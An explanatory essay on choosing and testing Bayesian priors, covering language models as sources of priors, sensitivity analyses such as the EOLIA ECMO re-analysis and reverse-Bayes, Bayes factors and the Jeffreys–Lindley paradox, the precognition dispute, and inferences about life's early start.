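A language model is trained on much of the published literature and answers in seconds, so several groups have tried using one in place of an expert. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for priors on the coefficients of two regressions. One predicted heart disease from factors such as age, sex and cholesterol, and the other predicted the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They asked each model for moderately informative and weakly informative sets of priors, with a justification for every number and a stated level of confidence in each set.

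All three models got the direction of the effects right, for example that men have a higher risk of heart disease and that more water weakens concrete. They were worse at estimating the size of the effects and their own uncertainty. For heart disease, each model assigned 60% or 65% confidence to its moderately informative set, but many of those priors were so narrow that they barely overlapped with the estimates from the data. Claude's and Gemini's weakly informative sets matched the data better, while ChatGPT's were too wide to be useful. For concrete, Claude's and Gemini's moderately informative sets did best, so an analyst couldn't have known in advance which set to trust.

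The data are an imperfect standard for judging these priors, because nearly half the people in the heart disease dataset had the disease, far more than in the general population. Riegler and colleagues accept that some of the disagreement between the priors and the data may come from the sample. The models' output also included citations to respected research, such as the Framingham Heart Study, but the prompt contained an instruction to simulate consulting the literature, so the citations don't establish where the numbers came from. An analyst who had to satisfy the FDA would need to check the cited studies, and could then build the prior from them directly.

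None of the suggested priors improved predictions significantly, which is unsurprising because both datasets were large enough to outweigh any reasonable prior. Riegler and colleagues mention an earlier study by Capstick and colleagues that did find an improvement, in predicting urinary tract infections in people with dementia.

### A test with small samples

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested priors from language models on samples of 20 to 50 observations, where a prior should matter most. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for the mean and standard deviation of a normal prior on each regression coefficient. They fitted the regression to a small random sample, predicted the remaining cases, and repeated this 100 times for each main benchmark. They compared these priors with the best of several conventional priors centred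 on zero, which is a harder test than comparing them with a flat prior.

A model may do well on a famous dataset because its training data included the answers. Zou and Liu therefore collected 1,434 home sales recorded in New York City between 20 May and 30 June 2026, too late to be in the models' training data. With 20 sales, Gemini's prior reduced the typical prediction error by 5.8%. The gain fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. The models' priors helped slightly on two of three other benchmarks. They did worse on the third, real Californian house prices, although a few extreme cases caused most of that loss.

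The information in the models' priors came mainly from the variables' names. When Zou and Liu replaced these with labels such as "feature_1", Claude returned a normal(0, 1) prior every time. In another test, they described three problems from physics and economics without giving the formulas. Gemini got the sign of every real effect right and gave every irrelevant variable a prior mean of exactly zero, but it got the sizes of the effects wrong. So the models can do more than recall published coefficients, but they predict an effect's direction better than its size.

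Zou and Liu then used a rule fixed in advance to select 18 more problems, with Gemini supplying the priors. With 20 observations, the prior reduced the error on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It increased the error on four, by 8.8% to 57%, and made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four harmful cases were artificial datasets whose descriptions didn't match the process that generated them, so an analyst with a well-described problem may face less risk.

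### Why averaging doesn't help

Zou and Liu found that the average of 20 answers from language models was no more accurate than a single answer. Averaging worked for human experts because their errors differed, but the models' errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and the two companies' models.

Each answer consists of the truth, an error that all the answers share, and an error of its own. Averaging cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared error untouched. If each answer has error variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of K answers has the error variance

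v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

Averaging 20 answers would cut the typical error by 78% if the errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.95 between the errors, averaging cuts the typical error by 2.4%, so the 20 answers are worth about 1.05 independent ones.

Pooling the answers can make the problem worse by hiding it. One published method uses a logarithmic pool but gives every answer a weight of 1, instead of using weights that add up to 1. This treats every answer as new evidence, so 20 answers shrink the stated standard deviation by a factor of about 4.5. If the answers' errors had a correlation of 0.95, the pool's 95% interval would contain the truth only about 35% of the time, even if each answer's own interval contained it 95% of the time. Zou and Liu recommend averaging the means and keeping the full spread of the individual answers.

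Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report each variable's effect alone, whereas a regression coefficient measures its effect with the other variables held fixed. For example, homes with more rooms sell for more, largely because they are bigger, so an extra room adds less once the regression accounts for floor area. On the Californian data, removing this mistake lowered the correlations between models' errors from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. However, asking the models for the effect with other variables held fixed didn't correct their answers. Zou and Liu haven't tested whether the strongest models share errors to the same degree, because most of their experiments used the smaller Gemini model.

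### Letting the data set the width

The models' stated uncertainty is no more reliable. Zou and Liu cite a 2026 study by Hobor and colleagues, *Bayesian elicitation with LLMs*, in which 95% intervals from eleven models contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Even the overconfident human experts described earlier did better. If the models' errors were normal and centred on the truth, their intervals would have to be 3 to 17 times as wide to reach 95% coverage, and an analyst who used them unchanged would overstate the prior's effective sample size by a factor of 11 to 300. *OpenEstimate*, a 2026 study by Renda and colleagues, found that the confidence of six leading models was only weakly related to their accuracy, so widening every interval by the same factor would not make them reliable.

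Zou and Liu's alternative is to keep the model's guesses as the centre of the prior and let the data determine its width. The method chooses the width that makes the observed data most probable. When the input variables are uncorrelated, this gives a simple formula:

prior variance = average of (data estimate − model's guess)² − sampling variance

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose the sampling variance is 0.05. If the average squared gap between the guesses and the data estimates is 0.09, chance explains most of it. The prior variance is then 0.04, and the guesses keep 56% of the weight. If the average squared gap is 0.55, the prior variance is 0.50 and the guesses keep only 9%.

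In a test where the true coefficients were random numbers, so that a model's knowledge could only mislead, this method cut the harm relative to a normal(0, 1) prior to about a quarter. On the air quality data, one of the four harmful cases, it cut the increase in error from 17.5% to 4.3%. When the guesses were good, however, using the models' own widths gave slightly better predictions. The method also uses the same data to set the prior and to update it, and its 90% intervals contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients, so an analyst shouldn't rely on those intervals.

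A robust mixture of the model's prior and a weak one was the safest option on the external problems. Its error was at most 7.5% above that of the best choice in hindsight, compared with up to 13.9% for a rule that either accepted the model's prior or rejected it outright. All these safeguards compare the prior with the data, so they can't detect an error the two share. Zou and Liu give the example of house prices that reflect past discrimination. A model trained on texts from the same society may produce a prior with the same bias, which the data would then appear to confirm.

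## How do analysts test whether a conclusion depends on the prior?

Another analyst could reasonably have chosen a different prior, whatever the original was based on. In a sensitivity analysis, analysts repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors to see whether the conclusion changes. The FDA asks drug companies for these checks. *Bayesian statistics* (2026), a primer for clinicians who treat surgical patients, lists them among the current answers to the complaint that priors are subjective.

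The simplest method is to compare the results under three priors: a sceptical prior, which assumes that the treatment probably does little, an enthusiastic prior, which assumes that it probably works, and a neutral prior, which leaves the answer almost entirely to the data. The FDA suggests using sceptical priors to guard against stopping a trial early because of lucky results. Enthusiastic priors can guard against giving up too soon. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of trial methods, recommends that investigators stop a trial as hopeless only if the results would convince even someone who expected the treatment to work.

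### A trial of heart-lung support

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through a machine that adds oxygen to it. The EOLIA trial randomly assigned 249 patients with very severe lung failure either to early ECMO or to ordinary ventilation, with ECMO available as a rescue. Within 60 days, 35% of the ECMO group and 46% of the control group died. The relative risk, which is the first death rate divided by the second, was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.04. The p-value was 0.09, which is not statistically significant by the usual convention, and the trial had stopped early for futility. According to one editorial, routine ECMO was no better than keeping it for rescue, while according to another, it probably had some benefit.

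Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability*, re-analysed the trial with five such priors, each a normal distribution on the logarithm of the relative risk. They set the widths by asking what each kind of doctor would find surprising. The sceptic gives a 5% chance that the relative risk is 0.67 (the effect EOLIA was designed to detect) or less, and the strong sceptic gives a 5% chance that it is 0.78 or less. Both enthusiasts give ECMO a 5% chance of being harmful. To make the priors easier to judge, they also translated each one into an imaginary earlier trial that would justify it. For a sixth analysis, they based the prior on previous ECMO studies.

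| Prior | Median relative risk (SD of its logarithm) | Equivalent earlier trial | Probability of lower mortality, before EOLIA | After EOLIA | Probability that ECMO saves at least 10 in 100 patients, after EOLIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly enthusiastic | 0.67 (0.25) | 100 patients, deaths cut by 33% | 95% | 99% | 65% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 0.78 (0.15) | 264 patients, deaths cut by 22% | 95% | 99% | 51% |
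| Neutral | 1.0 (10) | Essentially none | 50% | 96% | 53% |
| Sceptical | 1.0 (0.24) | 100 patients, no difference | 50% | 93% | 30% |
| Strongly sceptical | 1.0 (0.15) | 264 patients, no difference | 50% | 88% | 13% |
| Previous studies at full weight | From the studies | From the studies | Not stated | 99% | 79% |

The conclusion that ECMO lowers mortality by any amount holds under every prior in the table for a hospital that wants to be 80% sure, but not for one that wants to be 95% sure. The size of the benefit depends much more on the prior, since the probability of saving at least 10 in 100 patients ranges from 13% to 79%. Goligher and colleagues also leave open whether hospitals should use early ECMO routinely, which also depends on its costs and adverse effects.

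The neutral prior's 96% adds little to the original report. With a nearly flat prior and a normal model, the probability of benefit is one minus half the p-value, which here is 95.5%. The re-analysis uses the same data to answer a different question, and repeating it with the other priors tests how far that answer can be trusted.

Every prior gives at least an even chance of benefit at the start, because even the strong sceptic's prior is centred on no effect. Suppose a doctor expected ECMO to raise mortality by 10% and was as confident as the strong sceptic. In a normal approximation, the doctor's probability of benefit would rise from 26% to about 75%. Goligher and colleagues argue that the strong sceptic already marks the limit of reasonable doubt, because no ECMO trial in the current era had enrolled 264 patients and found no difference. But a doctor could base doubts on other intensive-care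 treatments that had failed, much as the FDA allows for related drugs.

A 2022 health technology assessment, *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, objects that the re-analysis was unplanned and that its priors were so flexible that they could account for the apparent benefit. The objection about flexibility is hard to sustain when the neutral prior gives 96%. The objection about planning is stronger, because Goligher and colleagues chose their priors after EOLIA's results were public, and they accept that by then they could no longer get expert opinions uninfluenced by those results. In their defence, they kept the trial's original hypothesis and main outcome, and they reported every prior rather than a favourite.

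Conflicts like the one over EOLIA are unusual. Yarnell, Abrams and colleagues, in *Clinical trials in critical care*, re-analysed trials of treatments for critical illness and found that Bayesian and conventional analyses agreed in most cases.

### How sceptical must a sceptic be?

An analyst can choose the posterior and calculate the prior that would produce it, instead of choosing a sceptical prior and calculating the posterior. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception in 1950. Suppose someone guesses three random digits in a row correctly. The chance of doing so by luck is 1 in 1,000, while someone with perfect extrasensory perception would be certain to succeed. The guesses therefore multiply the odds in favour of extrasensory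 perception by 1,000. Anyone who still thinks luck is more likely must have started with odds below 1 in 1,000, a threshold that believers and sceptics can agree on even if their priors differ.

The same calculation works for a treatment effect. Suppose a trial estimates the effect as x with standard error σ, and let z = x/σ. A sceptic's prior is normal with mean 0 and variance gσ², so a small g means strong scepticism. The updating rule for normal distributions gives

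posterior mean = x × g/(1 + g)

posterior standard deviation = σ × √[g/(1 + g)]

The 95% credible interval just reaches zero when the posterior mean is 1.96 posterior standard deviations from zero, that is, when z × √[g/(1 + g)] = 1.96. Solving for g gives

g = 1 / (z²/1.96² − 1)

Held and colleagues apply this formula to RECOVERY, a trial of corticosteroids for hospital patients with COVID-19. In the data they use, 95 of 324 patients on steroids died, compared with 283 of 683 others. The estimated effect on the log-odds of death is −0.53, with a standard error of 0.145, so z is about −3.7 and g is about 0.4. The sceptic's prior then has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.18. To remain unconvinced, a doctor must have been 95% sure beforehand that the effect lies in this interval, where the largest reduction in the odds of death is about 16%. To justify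 that belief, an earlier trial would have needed to find no difference between the groups in 2,074 patients, about twice the 1,007 in the RECOVERY data.

EOLIA's 95% interval already includes no effect, so the result is inconclusive at that level even without a sceptical prior. Under the same normal model, bringing the probability of benefit down to 80% would take a prior equivalent to data from roughly 700 patients with no difference between the groups, nearly three times the number in EOLIA. A prior centred on no effect can't push the probability below 50%, however narrow it is.

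A sceptic can dismiss any significant result by choosing a narrow enough prior. In *Beyond ‘significance’*, Matthews (2018) therefore requires the sceptic to be "fair-minded", meaning they must allow some chance of a real effect. He then compares the calculated limit with what earlier studies support or, if there are no earlier studies, with the estimate itself. If the limit is larger than the estimate, a sceptic could have thought an effect of the reported size plausible and still not be convinced by the trial. A new finding passes this test if its estimate exceeds the limit, which happens when the p-value is below about 0.013, a stricter standard than the usual 0.05.

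Matthews also works backward from results that are not significant to find an advocate's prior that would make them convincing. REMAP-CAP, a smaller steroid trial, estimated the effect on the log-odds as −0.34, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.29. An advocate could call the benefit credible if outside evidence supported a reduction in the odds of death between 0% and 85%. That condition is stricter than it looks, because the advocate's prior already gives a 97.5% probability of benefit before the trial.

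Held and colleagues reverse Bayes' theorem to find a prior that they use only as a threshold, which readers can compare with the evidence they have. Some statisticians regard reversing the theorem as cheating, since an analyst could choose whichever prior produces the desired answer. That objection would be right if the analyst then adopted the prior.

### Strengthening the prior or the data

Repeating an analysis by hand takes time, and a model with many parameters has too many priors to vary one by one. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic check that needs only one fit of the model. The check raises the prior to a power α, which strengthens the prior if α is above 1 and weakens it if below 1. For a normal prior, this divides the variance by α. The check then does the same to the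 likelihood, which is roughly like having more or fewer observations. A power prior also uses an exponent to discount an earlier study, but here the analyst uses the changed version only to see how the results change.

The method is quick because software usually represents a posterior by several thousand random draws, and these can be reused:

1. Fit the model once and keep the draws.
2. To strengthen or weaken the prior, give each draw θ the weight p(θ)^(α−1), where p(θ) is its prior density. The altered posterior is proportional to p(θ)^α times the likelihood, and the original is proportional to p(θ) times the likelihood, so this weight is all that separates them.
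3. To strengthen or weaken the likelihood, use p(D | θ)^(α−1) instead.
4. Measure the distance between the weighted and unweighted draws for each parameter, and express it as a rate of change for each doubling of α.

Kallioinen and colleagues keep α close to 1, because a large change would leave a few draws with nearly all the weight. They suggest treating a rate of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, a rate of 0.05 corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

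The pattern of movement helps identify the cause. The table applies this idea to EOLIA, using a normal approximation and doubling α to make the changes visible. The last row keeps the trial's relative risk but only a twentieth of its information, as if the trial had stopped after about 12 patients. Brackets contain 95% credible intervals.

| Prior and data | Estimated relative risk | With the prior doubled | With the likelihood doubled |
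|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prior, full trial | 0.76 (0.55 to 1.04) | 0.76 (0.55 to 1.04) | 0.76 (0.61 to 0.95) |
| Strongly sceptical prior, full trial | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.09) | 0.92 (0.77 to 1.10) | 0.84 (0.70 to 1.01) |
| Strongly sceptical prior, a twentieth of the trial | 0.99 (0.74 to 1.32) | 0.99 (0.81 to 1.22) | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.30) |

With the neutral prior, only the likelihood matters, which is what designers of default priors hope for. With the strongly sceptical prior and the full trial, both matter, and they move the estimate in opposite directions. Kallioinen and colleagues interpret this pattern as prior–data conflict. In the last row, strengthening the prior narrows the interval considerably, while strengthening the likelihood hardly changes it, because the data contain so little information.

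Their examples with real data include both problems. In one, they predicted body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient a normal(0, 1) prior. The posterior looked reasonable, but the coefficient for wrist circumference was sensitive to both the prior (0.12) and the likelihood (0.09). Wrists vary much less than waists, so a prior that was weak for waists pulled the wrist coefficient toward zero. Switching to rstanarm's default priors, which account for differences in scale, moved the estimate from −1.45 to −1.86 and removed the sensitivity to the prior.

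The other example used six measurements to distinguish 100 genuine Swiss banknotes from 100 counterfeits. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, and most were hardly sensitive to the likelihood. As with the 1964 election survey, the data can't limit how large the coefficients are, because the measurements separate the two groups perfectly. The sensitivity would have remained under any choice of prior.

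### What power-scaling misses

Power-scaling makes a prior stronger or weaker, but it can't move the prior's centre alone, so it would never turn EOLIA's sceptical prior into one centred on harm. It has no effect on a flat prior, since a constant raised to any power is still a constant, so it wouldn't warn an analyst that a flat prior was badly chosen.

The check also tests only priors close to the original. In a study of 50 children with ear infections, Kallioinen and colleagues deliberately used an unreasonable prior for how much the children varied. The check flagged that parameter but not the treatment effects, even though these also changed under a more reasonable prior.

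In a model with groups, strengthening the likelihood imitates adding observations to each existing group, so it can't show what a sixth hospital would contribute to a study of five. The analyst should scale only the top-level priors, or the same change will enter the model twice.

A warning can appear when nothing is wrong. The strong sceptic's results would probably trigger the warning for prior–data conflict, yet EOLIA's result was only about 1.2 standard deviations from what that prior predicted, which is unsurprising. The warning indicates that a strong prior and the data disagree, but not whether they disagree more than they would by chance. If the sceptic had good reasons for the prior, sensitivity to it is part of the result. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear, which would mean using the data to choose the prior.

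### Reporting a range of answers

Five priors can't represent everything that reasonable people might believe, so robust Bayesian analysis uses a whole class of priors and reports the lowest and highest answers they give. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) quotes the principle behind this method from James Berger, who held that an answer is good only if any reasonable model and prior would give approximately the same one. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) quotes a similar concern from Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the view that probabilities are personal opinions. He wrote that any opinion is "only vaguely acceptable", especially the initial one, and wanted to know what happens when it changes a little.

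A common choice is the ε-contamination class, which Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied in detail. It contains every prior of the form

p(θ) = (1 − ε) × p₀(θ) + ε × q(θ)

where p₀ is the analyst's original prior, ε is the share of it that might be wrong, and q can be any distribution in some chosen set. It looks like the robust mixture used for earlier studies, but the analyst never settles on one q.

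An analyst could test the EOLIA result by using the sceptical prior as p₀, setting ε to 10% and letting q be any distribution. In the normal approximation, the probability of benefit then ranges from 86%, when q puts all its weight on exactly no effect, to 94%, when q puts it all on the observed relative risk of 0.76. The sceptical prior alone gives 92%. Raising ε to 50% widens the range to 55–98%, so the result looks robust with ε at 10% but not at 50%, even though the data and original prior are the same.

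Statisticians often narrow the range by restricting q to distributions with a single peak or some other plausible shape, because nobody would have believed in advance that the relative risk was exactly 0.76. Watson and Holmes describe the problem as choosing a class of distributions that captures the real doubts about the prior but is easy to specify and compute.

New data can even widen the range. For example, suppose one coin is fair and a second has an unknown bias. Before anyone tosses them, every prior in the class gives the fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone then tosses both and reports only that they match. The probability that the fair coin landed heads now equals the second coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) calls this effect dilation.

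When different priors give a range of answers, an analyst who must act needs a rule for choosing an action. One option is to find each action's highest expected loss under any prior in the class, then choose the action for which this loss is lowest. If the class includes every possible prior, the analyst ends up preparing for the worst case however strong the evidence against it. A smaller class makes the rule less pessimistic, but the decision then depends on which priors the analyst included.

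According to Watson and Holmes, research on these methods was very active from the 1980s to the mid-1990s and then declined, mainly because faster computation let analysts build more flexible models. They argue for reviving this research, partly because many current methods for large datasets use models that their designers know are approximations.

### Which alternatives are reasonable?

With all these methods, someone still has to judge which priors are worth considering. Goligher and colleagues had to decide where reasonable scepticism ends, a reverse-Bayes analysis needs outside evidence to compare with its threshold, and the robust range depends on ε. Even power-scaling, which seems to avoid the judgement, considers only stronger and weaker versions of a prior that somebody has already chosen. An analyst can make a result look robust by picking alternatives that barely differ, and a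 critic can make almost any result look fragile by including extreme ones.

Analyses that use a well-chosen set of priors can still all reach the same wrong answer if they share a mistake. Every analysis in the EOLIA table uses the same data, from a trial that stopped early and in which many control patients eventually received ECMO. If those features distorted the comparison, changing the prior on the relative risk would not reveal the distortion.

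In a more extreme version of Good's example, someone guesses 20 digits in a row correctly. Extrasensory perception is then more probable than luck for anyone whose prior odds for it were above 1 in 10²⁰, so almost every prior leads to the same conclusion. But the calculation includes only those two explanations. Suppose an analyst had also given a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to the guesser cheating by looking at the digits, and 1 in a million to extrasensory perception. Both explanations predict 20 correct guesses, so cheating would still be 1,000 times as probable as extrasensory perception.

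## When does the prior decide the conclusion?

Collecting more data usually weakens the prior's influence, as it did in the vaccine trial. But it may not in two common situations: when analysts test an exact hypothesis, such as the claim that a treatment has no effect, and when they try to learn from a single case how easily something happens. In both, analysts who agree on the data and the model can still reach opposite conclusions.

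### The Bayes factor

To compare two hypotheses, an analyst can divide the probability that one gave to the observed data by the probability that the other gave them. This ratio is the Bayes factor. Navarro (2023), in *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, interprets it as a weight of evidence, because it determines how far the data should shift someone's beliefs:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

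In Good's example, the three correctly guessed digits had a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favour of extrasensory perception over luck. That calculation needed no prior on the size of an effect, since each hypothesis gave the data a definite probability. "The treatment has some effect" doesn't do this until the analyst adds a prior that states how large the effect might be. Its probability for the data is then the likelihood averaged over that prior:

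p(D | some effect) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The same integral appears in the denominator of Bayes' theorem, where it only makes the posterior add up to 100%, but in a test it determines the answer.

Suppose an analyst takes n measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their average is z standard errors from zero. If there is no effect, the average comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. If there is an effect with a normal(0, τ) prior, the variance is τ² + 1/n, because uncertainty about the effect adds to the measurement error. Dividing the first density by the second gives

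Bayes factor for no effect = √(1 + nτ²) × exp[−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)]

Suppose z is 1.96, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. With 100 measurements and τ = 1, the two factors are 10.05 and 0.149, so the data favour "no effect" by 1.5 to 1. With τ = 10, the factors are 100 and 0.147, and the data favour "no effect" by about 15 to 1. Yet the estimated effect, assuming there is one, changes only from 0.194 to 0.196.

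The estimate and the test depend on different features of the prior. The data restrict the effect to a narrow range around 0.2, and both priors are almost flat across that range, so they lead to nearly the same posterior. But the wider prior is only a tenth as high there, because it spreads its probability over effects as large as 10 or 20, so it gives the observed result about a tenth of the probability that the narrower prior does. This difference in height changes the Bayes factor, but it cancels out when the posterior is normalized.

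| Prior standard deviation (τ) | Measurements | Estimate, if there is an effect | Bayes factor for "no effect" | Probability of no effect, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.20 | 15 | 94% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 15 | 94% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 147 | 99% |

The first row uses the prior width most favourable to an effect, yet the data favour an effect by only 2.1 to 1, which is weak support for a result that many journals would call significant. Widening the prior from there increases the support for "no effect" without limit. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) points out that a prior with infinite variance leads the analyst to choose "no effect" whatever the data, so the improper priors that often work for estimation are useless for testing whether an effect exists.

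An analyst who widens a prior to be cautious about an estimate is therefore making a strong claim when the same prior is used in a test. The same arithmetic explains why widening the vague part of a robust mixture made the analyst rely more on the earlier trial. An analyst who power-scales the prior and looks only at the estimate would miss the prior's effect on the test, because the estimate hardly changes. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021) warn in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* that priors influence Bayes factors even when the data are strongly informative.

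### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

In the formula, n and τ appear only as the product nτ². Taking 100 times as many measurements therefore has the same effect on the Bayes factor as making the prior ten times as wide, provided z stays the same. In the last row of the table, a million measurements give a p-value of 0.05, which by the usual convention is evidence against "no effect", but the same measurements give a Bayes factor of 147 in favour of "no effect". Harold Jeffreys described this conflict in 1939, and Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957.

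Neither calculation contains a mistake. With a million measurements, a result 1.96 standard errors from zero means an estimate of about 0.002. That is a little surprising if the effect is exactly zero, but far more surprising under a prior in which effects are typically around 1 in size. The p-value reflects only how surprising the result is if the effect is zero. The paradox also depends on z staying fixed as the sample grows, whereas a real effect makes z grow too. If the average is 0.2 after 1,000 measurements, the data favour an effect by about 15 million to 1 with τ = 1 and by about 1.5 million to 1 with τ = 10, so the choice of prior still changes the odds tenfold but no longer changes the conclusion.

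Analysts can avoid the paradox by not testing an exact value. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) suggests testing an interval instead, such as the range of effects too small to matter, so that a single prior can cover both hypotheses. This suits most medical treatments, whose effects are unlikely to be exactly zero. It suits particle physics less well, because an exact value is often a useful approximation there, according to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013).

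Analysts can also use a formal rule to choose the prior. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) describes a case in which an objective prior removes the dependence on sample size. In the example above, removing that dependence would require τ to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the analyst's view of plausible effects would depend on the number of measurements in the study.

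Yao and Gelman (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, reject conventional priors for this purpose. They accept Bayes factors for questions with truly separate answers, such as whether someone was at the scene of a crime, but not for deciding whether to include an extra coefficient in a regression. They grant that physicists usually know their units well enough to set a prior's width to within a factor of ten. Smaller errors can still add up in models with many parameters. For example, doubling the prior widths of ten coefficients can change a Bayes factor about 1,000-fold.

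### The dispute over precognition

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, as evidence that future events can affect people's present responses. In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues re-analysed the results with a default Bayesian t-test, which compares the hypothesis of no effect with an alternative that places a standard prior on the effect's size. They found the evidence "weak to nonexistent".

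Bem, Utts and Johnson replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that this prior was unrealistic and that a more reasonable one gave strong evidence for precognition. An online summary of the paper gives their Bayes factor as 13,669 and reports their complaint that the default prior put 57% of its probability on very large effects. That figure matches a Cauchy distribution with a scale of one standard deviation, if "very large" means more than 0.8 standard deviations in either direction. Precognition that strong would be hard to miss in daily life.

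The choice of prior can greatly change the measured strength of evidence. Suppose 100 participants in an experiment show an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, so that z is 2.5. The Cauchy prior gives a Bayes factor of 1.7 in favour of an effect, while a normal(0, 0.3) prior gives 5.3. No normal prior centred on zero gives more than 5.5, so one such experiment is modest evidence at best.

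The difference can grow when an analyst combines experiments. If nine identical results each measured a separate effect, the analyst could multiply their Bayes factors to get about 120 to 1 under the Cauchy prior and 3 million to 1 under the normal one. If all nine measured the same effect, the analyst would use the prior only once, and the two combined Bayes factors would again differ by a factor of about three. So the analyst must also make an assumption about how the experiments' effects are related.

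Wagenmakers and his co-authors answered that a robustness analysis "confirmed our skeptical conclusions", according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*. The made-up example suggests how both sides could have calculated correctly. Individual experiments can be unconvincing under any reasonable prior width, even though their combined Bayes factor is enormous under a narrow prior.

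The default test has the advantage that it wasn't designed for Bem's data, whereas Bem and his co-authors proposed their prior after the results were public. But a default prior can still describe the effects in a particular field poorly. Replication Index's *Why Psychologists Should Not Change The Way They Analyze Their Data* (2015) objects in its subtitle that "The Devil is in the Default Prior". *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor* argues that psychologists fail to turn what they know into a prior and, when they use a default instead, fail to choose one that gives well-calibrated results. Navarro still finds Bayes factors useful when she trusts the prior, but reports that her inferences went wrong every time she tried to automate them.

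Bem and his co-authors had a good case against the default prior, but being right about it would not establish precognition. Someone who began with odds of 1 in a million would put its probability at only 1.3% after a Bayes factor of 13,669. Wagenmakers and colleagues also objected that Bem's analysis was partly exploratory. Researchers who look for patterns in the data before deciding what to test can find apparent effects even if precognition does not exist. Neither side's Bayes factor allows for this, just as the calculation about guessed digits left out cheating. This objection is stronger than the one about width because it applies whichever prior the analyst uses.

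### Does life begin easily?

Earth probably had oceans by 4.4 billion years ago, and rocks about 3.5 billion years old contain abundant signs of life. Many scientists have inferred from this early start that life begins easily wherever conditions resemble early Earth's.

A selection effect complicates this inference. If intelligent beings take billions of years to evolve, they can only find themselves on planets where life began early, even if life almost never begins. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) built a model to measure how much evidence the early start provides after allowing for this effect.

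They treat the origin of life as a random event with a constant rate of λ per billion years, so the chance that it happens within a time t is 1 − exp(−λt). They then consider only planets where life began early enough to produce observers by now, and calculate the proportion on which it began as early as it did on Earth:

likelihood = [1 − exp(−λt₁)] / [1 − exp(−λt₂)]

Here t₁ is the longest time life could have taken to appear on Earth, and t₂ is the longest it could have taken and still left time for observers to evolve. In the paper's "optimistic" scenario, t₁ is 0.2 billion years and t₂ is 3 billion years.

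If the rate λ is very high, life nearly always starts at once and the likelihood is 1. If λ is very low, life almost never starts, but when it does, any moment in the 3 billion years is equally probable, so the likelihood is 0.2/3, or 1/15. The early start therefore favours very high rates over very low ones by about 15 to 1. But it doesn't favour one very low rate over another, because the likelihood is 1/15 whether the rate produces life once per galaxy or once in the observable universe.

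Spiegel and Turner tried three priors, one uniform in the rate λ, one uniform in its logarithm, and one uniform in 1/λ, the average waiting time. All three have an upper limit on the rate of 1,000 per billion years, and the logarithmic prior also needs a lower limit. The table shows the results of applying their likelihood to each prior.

| Prior | Lowest rate allowed (per billion years) | Chance that λ is below 1, before | After |
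|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the rate | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Uniform in the logarithm | 10⁻³ | 50% | 9% |
| Uniform in the logarithm | 10⁻¹¹ | 79% | 24% |
| Uniform in the logarithm | 10⁻²² | 88% | 38% |
| Uniform in the waiting time | 10⁻³ | 99.9% | 99.4% |

(Spiegel and Turner give about 12% rather than 9% for the second row.) The first and last priors look equally neutral, yet one makes it nearly certain that life starts quickly and the other makes it nearly certain that it doesn't. As with the cubes, the difficulty is that a flat prior on the rate isn't flat on the waiting time. Spiegel and Turner prefer the logarithmic prior because it doesn't favour any order of magnitude, but the result depends on its lower limit, which nobody knows how to set. They conclude that the early start is encouraging but consistent with life being extremely rare.

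They also explain that a 2002 analysis by Lineweaver and Davis was much more optimistic because it implicitly used a uniform prior on the probability that life arises within a billion years, which almost entirely rules out very low rates. Brewer had independently traced the optimism to this prior in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008).

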